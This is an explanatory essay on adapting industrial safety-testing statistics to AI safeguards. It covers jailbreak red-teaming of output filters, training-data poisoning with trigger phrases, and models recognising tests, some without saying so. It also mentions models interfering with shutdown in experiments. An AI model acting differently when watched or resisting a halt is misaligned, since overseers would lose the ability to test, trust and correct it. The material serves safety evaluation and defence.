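Faster computers have also let testers run more tests. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes running software on simulated hardware, which could allow many tests at once. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap simulation had made longer tests practical, but warned that doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the results then matter more. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a PFD of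 0.0001. How much testing can establish depends on the system and on what its owner can spend.

### When the assumptions fail

The zero-failure calculation assumes that testers choose demands at random from those the device will meet. Suppose one overfill in ten happens while a ship is pumping petrol at double the usual rate, and the trip is always too slow to stop these overfills. The trip's PFD is then at least 0.1. If staff run all 598 tests at the usual rate, the trip can still pass every one. A random selection would include about 60 tests at the higher rate and expose the fault almost at once. The assumption fails completely if an attacker chooses the demands.

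*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, draws its tests at random from a model of how a device will be used. For one set of motor protection relays, the model covered start-up, normal operation and two kinds of depressurisation. The tests showed a probability of failure on demand below 0.01 and cost £50,000 to £70,000. The model is a judgement about what will happen at the plant, and drawing more tests from it won't cover a situation it leaves out.

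The next assumption is that the trials are independent. A shutdown system that resets after each demand comes close to meeting it, because the software starts every test in the same state. If one success makes the next more likely, a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it would be from independent trials. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the first, so a shutdown system with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 has a 99.5% chance of passing them all, however many are run.

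Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who thinks there is a small chance, say 5%, that results are linked in this way. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long perfect run could also mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and Salako and Zhao report that the fall seems to be much less of a problem if the assessor also allows some chance that the software has no faults.

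Testers also have to recognise every failure. If their checking program misses half of them, 598 apparent successes support a PFD of only 0.01. The right response to every demand on a shutdown system is to shut down, so a faulty system that always shuts down would get a perfect score if the tests contained only demands. Testers therefore also need to include cases in which the system should do nothing.

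Finally, the device must stay the same throughout the tests. EDF Energy tested a detector that was supposed to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In a series of more than 3,000 tests, it missed some changes just past that limit. The testers found an undocumented feature that rounded the seven seconds down to five. A steady rise of 60 units in seven seconds is only about 43 in five, which would explain the missed changes. They changed the settings and ran a new set of tests, and the detector passed them all.

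Restarting the test count from zero after a failure assumes that the repair worked and did no other damage. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the example that needs 4,602 successful tests, one failure raises the total to 9,229, even if it happened on the first test. With the cautious starting beliefs, the total is between 52,000 and 63,000.

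## What has to change when the hazard is an AI system

Engineers who calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a petrol tank's overfill trip can assume that petrol rises the same way in a test as in an accident. An AI system may behave differently in a test, because some models can tell when they are being tested. People who misuse AI systems also look for faults in the safeguards. Five assumptions from industrial safety therefore need checking before the same methods are applied to a filter or a kill switch.

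| What industry assumes | What can differ with AI | What testers can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demands arrive by chance | Attackers look for a gap and reuse it | Measure the effort needed to defeat the device |
| The hazard behaves the same way in a test | A model may recognise the test | Make tests realistic and measure how easily the model recognises them |
| Different protections mostly fail separately | A filter and the model it checks may make the same mistakes | Test each protection on the cases that the others missed |
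| The device stays the same long enough to collect failure records | Developers replace models within weeks or months | Treat every new version as a modified device |
| Everyone can see whether the harm happened | People disagree about which answers are harmful | Fix the scoring rule before the test |

### Attackers choose the demands

A filter that blocks 99% of test prompts can still miss nearly everything from an attacker who has found a jailbreak and keeps reusing it.

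The risk grows when people share the prompts that get through. Suppose ten people try 50 prompts each, and every prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone working alone has about a 40% chance of finding one that does. If the ten share their discoveries, there is about a 99% chance that all of them end up with one.

Developers' own figures show how much repeated attempts matter. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, the success rate per try would be only about 7%, so a developer that published the single-try figure would report a rate about one-seventh as high for the same safeguards.

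Random tests can also miss a gap. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it misbehave in response to specific prompts. Testers who draw their prompts from ordinary use would almost never include the attacker's trigger phrase. They could run 5,000 tests, as many as were run on the Sizewell B software, without learning whether the model had this flaw.

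### Safes rated in minutes

Burglars, too, choose the demands they place on a safe, and the safe industry has long tested against them. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) describes how testers attack a sample in a laboratory with good tools and techniques, and rate the design by how long it resists. The rating does not mean that the safe is impossible to open.

UL, an American certification company, defines classes of safe in its standard *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). In the simplest burglary class, TL-15, the door must withstand 15 minutes of attack with tools. In the most demanding class that UL (2009) lists, TXTL-60X6, the door and body must withstand 60 minutes of attack with tools, torches and explosives. According to the seller Dean Safe, testers count only the time when a tool is working on the safe, so replacing a broken drill bit doesn't count.

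These times sound short because the tests favour the attacker. Blaze notes that some government safes are rated at zero minutes against force, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more.

A safe's rating in minutes helps its owner decide what other protection it needs. A 30-minute safe may be enough if an alarm brings guards within ten minutes, but not if the building is empty all weekend. Similarly, a filter that takes 40 hours to defeat may be adequate if the developer reliably notices the attempts and closes the account within ten hours, but not if the attacker can open another account and carry on.

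A rating covers only the kind of attack the testers tried. Matt Blaze points out that most commercial safes have locks meant to resist non-experts, so someone practised in lock manipulation can open even a formidable safe without leaving evidence. The best class of lock must withstand at least 20 hours of expert manipulation, but few safes have one. *Afterword by Matt Blaze* gives a similar warning about ciphers. People can estimate the work needed to break a cipher and are tempted to treat that estimate as a measure of the whole system's security, but an attacker might use a software bug or blackmail instead. A filter's rating likewise means little if another route to the model has no filter.

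### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested plants' defences with mock assaults since 1991, according to its factsheet *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The NRC first defines the attackers a plant must be able to stop, including their equipment and tactics, and calls this definition the design-basis threat. The untrained person with $30,000 and 100 hours serves the same purpose in the claim for the output filter.

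The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors walk round the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a mock-up. They then plan assaults on the weaknesses they found, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or spent fuel. One team of guards tries to stop them using simulated weapons, while another protects the plant as usual.

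The NRC held 33 of these exercises in 2025, at power plants and one fuel facility. It judged 30 effective and two ineffective. It rated the other marginal because the guards lost part of a set of vital equipment but not the whole set. Two failures in 33 is a 6% failure rate against a skilled opponent who has studied the defences. This isn't a PFD, because the inspectors deliberately aimed at weak points, but it is more useful to know.

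Earlier results were much worse. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a critic of the NRC.

The choice of attacker can affect the result of a test. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the agency should only observe a security exercise run by the plant's operator (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Before then, operators will also have a larger part in planning the scenarios. The NRC (2026) argues that this uses their resources better and leaves the agency with the power to approve the scenarios. Lyman objects that operators who run their own exercises have many opportunities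 to help their guards win. An AI developer that chooses its own red team has the same conflict of interest.

### What a failed attack proves

A red team that defeats a filter has found a gap, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on how hard the team tried. Suppose one person spends 300 hours without success, and assume that such a person would find gaps at a constant average rate. The zero-failure calculation then gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/300, or one success per 100 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker would have a 63% chance of success within 100 hours (1 − e⁻¹), so the failed 300-hour search does not rule out a filter that most such attackers would defeat.

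The stricter claim for the output filter was that a person with 100 hours would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of success. To support that with 95% confidence, 59 people would have to spend 100 hours each and all fail. This comes to 5,900 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A large company can do this, though perhaps not for every new version.

The 59 attempts also have to be independent. If the testers all have the same training and try the same ideas, 59 attempts may be little better evidence than a few. The result also applies only to attackers who have similar skills and use methods known at the time of the test. Blaze makes the same point about safes, whose ratings don't give a true minimum for the time a burglar needs, because someone may invent a better tool.

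The effort needed to break a safeguard is still a better measure than the percentage of prompts it blocks, because developers can compare the hours and dollars required with what a likely attacker has and with their own response time. But once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 200 hours to find, the next person may need only minutes to copy it. Developers therefore need to know how long the first successful attack takes and how quickly they can block it afterwards.

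### When a model recognises a test

A trip's float responds the same way whether a technician or rising petrol lifts it. But engineers have met hazards that behaved differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and measurements on ordinary roads exposed the difference.

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

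They then calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.83.

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not what they would detect unprompted. The choice of questions changed some scores by up to 0.08. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

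Developers might instead count how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but this count can fall even as another measure of awareness rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

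The same difficulty affects later models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of tests, which it doesn't always put into words. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

It is less clear whether this awareness changes what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But an odd or alarming request might make a model both suspect a test and refuse.

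Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, but their results vary. When Anthropic suppressed the activity linked to this awareness inside Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, with little effect on most other tests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The tests may have made the model look safer than it is, or suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also help in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes other work in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. Testers therefore can't ignore the problem, but they have no standard way to correct for it.

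An AI model may behave differently under test, and how much this distorts the results for an add-on depends on how the add-on is tested. If testers give a filter a fixed collection of harmful answers, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote them would have behaved differently in real use. If they test the filter and model together, a model that behaves better under test will give the filter fewer harmful answers to catch. Kill switch tests are more vulnerable to this problem because testers have to halt a running model. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and one that accepts a halt during an obvious drill might not accept one at other times.

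Volkswagen's case suggests testing in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use. Testers can base their tasks on real work and run them through the normal product without announcing a test. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its result. Readers can then give less weight to a good score on an obvious test, though this doesn't correct the score itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become harder because more models recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

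### Filters that share the model's mistakes

Industrial plants often fit two different devices to guard against common-cause failure. AI developers who use one language model to check another may get less protection from this approach, because the two models may share much of their training text.

Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and its filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the mistakes were independent, 0.25% of the requests would get past both. But if the filter misses half of the answers that the model should have refused to give, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. The filter's overall miss rate doesn't show how often the two fail together, so testers have to run the filter on the model's own failures and count how many it catches.

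Buying the filter from another company doesn't guarantee that it will be independent of the model it checks. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had six models from three companies judge each other's records of real use. All six rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as looking most like real use. Models barely favoured their own family, so the bias was common to all three companies' models. The experiment was about recognising tests, so it doesn't show that models share blind spots for harmful content to the same degree.

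Protections that work in different ways are more likely to fail separately. A limit on how many requests an account can make, for example, doesn't depend on any model understanding the requests.

### Too little time to collect failures

To show that the petrol tank's trip had a low enough failure rate, a company needed 100 similar trips to go about three and a half years without a dangerous fault. AI developers rarely keep the same model and filter for that long. Bengio and colleagues partly blame the pace of development for the lack of data on how well safeguards work in practice. Ratings for safes are less affected by this problem, and Blaze thinks they may be precise because the industry has a long history and its technology is relatively stable.

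Bengio and colleagues also found that the developer-reported success rate of prompt injection attacks fell across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. This trend is encouraging, but it can't establish the failure rate of a new model. Claude's ability to recognise tests more than tripled in a single update, so other properties that matter to safety might change as quickly.

AI filters face plenty of demands. A filter on a busy service may check more requests in a day than the number of demands an industrial trip meets in its lifetime. But developers can count what the filter blocked much more easily than what it missed. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic data on how often even well-documented misuse, such as fraud and blackmail, happens and how much damage it does.

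Industry validates a safety device again after modifying it. An AI developer can run a fixed set of old attacks on each new version to check that earlier repairs still hold. The developer also needs people to try new attacks, because a filter could be trained to stop every old one and still have new gaps. Results from the previous version can guide the search for new attacks, but the developer has to justify counting them towards the new version's total.

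Waiting for better evidence may also leave people exposed to serious harm, but if governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma."

### Agreeing on what counts as harm

It is easy to tell whether a tank has overflowed. It is harder to tell whether an AI model's output is harmful, because the same paragraph might help a student pass an exam or help someone make a poison. Bengio and colleagues note that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for the wide range of real uses.

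The NRC's mock assaults show one way to make a vague harm testable. Each plant has target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or uncover the spent fuel. Umpires can check whether the attackers got to everything in one set, so they don't have to judge whether the attack would have been a disaster. The claim for the output filter similarly required usable answers to more than 10 of 100 chosen questions.

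People still have to judge which answers are usable. Two specialists can score the same answers separately, without knowing whether the filter was on. If they disagree on one answer in 20, the test can't support a claim that the filter misses fewer than one in 100. Scoring answers one at a time also misses harm that builds up across many answers, such as a fraud carried out through 50 innocent-looking messages.

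Whoever defines failure can also change who passes. According to Lyman, the NRC has proposed a rule under which an attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident wouldn't count as sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public were within acceptable limits. An AI developer could likewise improve its test results by narrowing its definition of a harmful answer.

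### Functional safety or security?

The SILs and failure calculations used for the tank come from a branch of engineering called functional safety. Its practitioners disagree about how much of it to apply to AI.

Some want AI developers to adopt much more of industrial safety practice. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that developers should define where and how a system will operate before they assess its risks, as makers of automated vehicles do. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI in public services and infrastructure, drew on accidents involving older software to argue that safety depends on the people and organisations around a system as well as its technology. On that view, a developer can't show that a model is safe by testing the model alone. The international standards bodies published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI inside safety devices and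 conventional devices that protect against AI. In it, they accept that existing standards don't suit every kind of AI. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost everything a critical component can do. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical software, argued in 2024 that this is infeasible for components that learn from data. They would rather trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can understand. But they acknowledge that a guard often needs AI of its own to perceive what is going on.

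A simple output filter can't reliably tell a dangerous explanation from a harmless one. A kill switch that cuts the power doesn't have to interpret what the AI writes. Engineers can estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for its relay and wiring in the usual way, but not for the monitoring program or person that decides when to use it.

Security specialists start from the attacker. In the strictest version of their approach, the designer assumes an extremely capable opponent and calls the system insecure as soon as anyone finds a weakness. Every current filter would probably fail that test, whether it lasts ten minutes or 1,000 hours, but effort ratings can distinguish between the two. A developer that thinks only about attackers may still overlook a filter that crashed last week or that staff left in trial mode, and failure analysis is good at finding those faults.

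A developer can use both approaches, since they deal with different failures. It is harder to decide whether a filter should have a safety integrity level (SIL). A failure rate makes sense for crashes and similar faults if the developer has the records to calculate it. For deliberate attacks, a SIL would be misleading because it implies that performance is stable. An industrial trip that meets SIL 2 this month will very probably meet it next month, but a filter's resistance could disappear within hours if someone posts a working jailbreak.

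## Testing an output filter

The example claim for an output filter is that a person with no scientific training who spends 100 hours trying to defeat it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, and that the filter blocks no more than 1 in 200 harmless requests. To test such a claim, a developer starts with measurements on stored examples, which take little effort, and ends with skilled people attacking the finished product. This order keeps experts from spending time on a filter that already fails on the stored examples.

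### Deciding what to forbid

Testers first need written criteria for which answers the filter should block and which it should let through. Programmers can't write these alone, because only a specialist knows which details would help someone make a weapon and which are in school textbooks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built from a document listing forbidden and permitted topics, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted topics include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Listing permitted topics matters because a filter trained only on what to block tends to block too much.

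Specialists also have to choose the test questions. When Anthropic had people attack an early version, more than 30 of their reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A developer could make the same filter look strong or weak by changing the questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered.

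### Measuring misses and wrong blocks

The developer then runs the filter on labelled examples and counts the harmful ones it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. The examples have to be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train the filter. Setting aside a random tenth of the collection isn't enough if the attacks in it are variations on attacks in the other nine-tenths. Sharma and colleagues therefore held out 5,681 attempts made by methods absent from the training data.

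In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to this filter. They tested it on attempts to get past it by people whose work was not used in training. But when they combined two filters, they chose the weighting that did best on the same test data, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did nearly as well.

Misses and wrong blocks both depend on the filter's threshold. Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrong blocks, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

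Wrong blocks are rare, so measuring their rate takes a large sample. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks five of 5,000 harmless conversations, or 0.1%. The true rate could easily be from 0.03% to 0.23%. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, that is between 3,000 and 23,000 wrong blocks a day. A sample of 100,000 conversations with 100 wrong blocks would narrow the range to between about 8,000 and 12,000.

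An average rate of wrong blocks can also hide higher rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong blocks increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. A developer should therefore report a separate rate for people whose ordinary work is close to the forbidden subject.

### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

Suppose 10 of the 10 million daily conversations are harmful. The filter catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

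| Conversations | Number a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, even though the filter correctly passes about 99.9% of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so the roughly 0.1% it wrongly flags still far outnumber the harmful ones. Catching every harmful conversation would add only half a correct flag a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

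These numbers may still be good enough for automatic blocking. The filter interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000 and stops nine or ten harmful ones. Most people would probably accept that if the harm is a recipe for a pathogen, but it would be absurd for mild rudeness. Closing the account after a single flag is much harder to justify, because more than 99.9% of the people who lost their accounts would be innocent.

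Having people review every flag would be expensive. At two minutes each, 10,000 flags would take 333 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for about 42 people. Each reviewer would see around 240 flags a day but only one real attempt every four or five days. ICI's warning about checkers who relax because the work is usually fine applies here. The user will also probably have finished the conversation by the time a reviewer reads it.

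A slower, more careful second filter could check the flagged conversations before a person reviews them. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about nine real attempts and 100 false alarms remain, which one person can review in under four hours. But the developer has to measure the 1% rate on the first filter's false alarms, because the two filters may make the same mistakes.

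Reviewers can also look for accounts that set off the filter repeatedly, because someone trying to defeat it usually will. That requires records, which some business customers don't want the developer to keep. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that misuse of stolen customer credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic, and describes a plan to store the records on systems the customer controls.

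Harm is also too rare for developers to test the filter on ordinary traffic alone. A random sample of a million conversations from this service would contain only about one that is harmful. Developers can use such a sample to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks harmless conversations, but they would learn almost nothing about what it misses. To measure misses, they have to create harmful examples or pay people to produce them.

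### Testing every route in the finished service

A filter can score well on stored examples and still fail in use, because testing the filter alone cannot reveal faults in the software around it. In Anthropic's first large test with human attackers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding software kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time).

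The end-to-end test has to cover every access route, and there can be many. Anthropic, for example, names seven products and cloud platforms that will support its new business safeguards. Outside testing often covers fewer routes. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology safety questions. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), the offer covered only the Codex desktop application.

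Testers should also check what the user gets after a block, because the filter fails if a harmful answer still reaches the user. For example, when the filter on Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, another Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Attackers who can change their approach

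A red team has to be free to adapt its attacks to the filter, as real attackers do. The developer should record how many hours each person spends, how many attempts they make, and whether a successful attack also works on other questions, because the main result is how much effort it takes to get past the filter.

Anthropic told its red team how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let participants resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted. Real attackers rarely get that much help, so this made the test harder for the system to pass. The payment rules made it easier. An answer counted once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to continue.

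Testers also have to judge whether the leaked text is useful. Sharma and colleagues had an unprotected model answer each question and listed the key points in its answers. A second program then counted how many of those points appeared in the text an attacker obtained. This is much better than counting any leak as a failure, but it can still mislead. Long answers scored well because they mentioned many things, even when they would have been little help. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the filter.

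An automatic grader can also fail by refusing to grade an answer. In a later public test, Anthropic's grader did this for about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes, but a single missed success can matter when there are only a few successes. Specialists should therefore read the most successful answers themselves, along with any the grader refused to grade.

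### Delay, cost and the filter switched off

A filter that checks only the complete answer delays every user. One that checks the text as the model writes it is faster, but the user may read the beginning of a harmful answer before the filter stops it. Developers need to measure the time to the first word and to the last, at both busy and quiet hours.

If a filter needs a lot of computing power, a developer may leave it off some of its products, which can affect safety. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) attributes much of the difference in protection between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they give the most advanced ones.

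Finally, testers repeat the same attacks with the filter switched off, because the model itself refuses some harmful requests and some attacks wouldn't produce anything useful even from an unprotected model.

Two of Anthropic's results show why an output filter should be tested both on and off. With the filters on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time in one test and 4.4% in another, about a ninefold difference. Most of that difference came from the attacks, which succeeded about 14% and 86% of the time with the filters off. The filters' effects were much closer, reducing successes about 28-fold in the first test and 20-fold in the second.

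### Constitutional Classifiers

Those results come from work Anthropic published in January 2025. The system had two filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic used a language model to write examples of harmful and harmless text in each category of the constitution, and trained the filters on them. After each token, the output filter estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the likelihood was too high.

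For two months, people tried to get a protected Claude model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic claims that participants spent over 3,000 hours on the work. Its central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, based partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

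None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine answered more than six questions to that standard. When Anthropic required a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

The prototype that withstood these attacks also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Attacks are much easier to stop when a filter blocks that much, and nobody could sell a product that refused so often. The result is good evidence that the approach can work, but it doesn't show much about how well a filter that people would use would perform.

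Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. That is partly because the sample was small, so the true increase could have been noticeably higher or close to zero.

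The example claim allowed the filter to wrongly block up to 1 in 200 harmless requests, or 0.5%. An increase of 0.38 points would fit within that limit. But when Anthropic used the improved method on the full range of weapons from the first test, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, which is over the limit. The best-known results from this work, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38-point increase in refusals, come from different filters. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

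### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least the first question, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

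This is consistent with the earlier result. By the zero-failure calculation, 3,000 hours without a success suggests only that people like these find a universal jailbreak less often than about once in 1,000 hours, and one in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. People who took the first result to mean that no such jailbreak existed read too much into it.

In some ways, the challenge was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants learned at once from a program whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the gap. But a real attacker can take longer than a week. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each, so the results are weak evidence about what someone who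 spends 100 hours could do.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept attacking the two-filter design and found more gaps. Cunningham and colleagues count 13 high-risk jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that get substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these worked on all eight, and the people who found them reported that they took 27 hours to find on average.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that considers the question and answer together. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first stage that sends only suspicious conversations to a more careful second one. In the final version, the first stage is a simple calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The second stage is a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. The two stages' judgements overlapped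 less than those of two separate language models, which is some evidence that using different methods makes shared mistakes less common.

| Version | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Filter's computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
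| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final version needs 3.5% of the computing that the two-filter design did. If that design still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the final version adds about 1%.

The improvement in wrong blocks is less impressive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their figure for the two-filter design is 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of trial use on real traffic, when the filter sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. At 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

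The final version may well be the strongest of the four, but the evidence for that is also limited. Its test found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the final version were no better than the two-filter design, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, that chance would be close to 50%. The test also used different questions and payments from some earlier tests.

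This test wouldn't support the example claim either. People spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. One success in 1,736 hours puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about one per 366 hours. At that rate, someone with 100 hours would have a 24% chance of success, nearly five times the limit. An untrained attacker would probably do much worse than the people Anthropic recruited, but this test can't measure how much worse.

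In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the two-stage version that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer worried about well-resourced attackers therefore can't rely on hours of testing by less expert people.

### Filter results in the newest system cards

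When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and tests. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity filter because the model was more capable. The filter will block some harmless or borderline requests by design, though Anthropic expects fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary.

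Anthropic reports in both cards that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its term for the most serious kind. How much this shows depends on how much effort went into the attacks.

Anthropic has been reducing the number of blocks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the share of tasks on one benchmark that set off Anthropic's filters fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that early tests of Fable 5.2 on three Anthropic products produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

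Since harmful conversations are usually rare, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes. But a developer can also get 55% fewer blocks by raising the threshold and missing more attacks. To tell whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient, an outsider would need the results of the same attacks on both versions. Suspicion of being tested was also more common in Fable 5.2 than in other recent Claude models, so tests of the model and filter together may be less realistic than before.

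OpenAI's best-known figure for GPT-6 Astra measures how often the model itself refuses requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share the model failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the tests resemble real attacks. OpenAI also uses separate filters and later checks for misuse. A test of the filters would need to measure how many of the remaining 8.5% they catch.

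OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and had automated attackers look for new ones. OpenAI says Astra gives safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer unnecessary refusals. These claims, like Anthropic's, come from the company that sells the model.

### How long experts need

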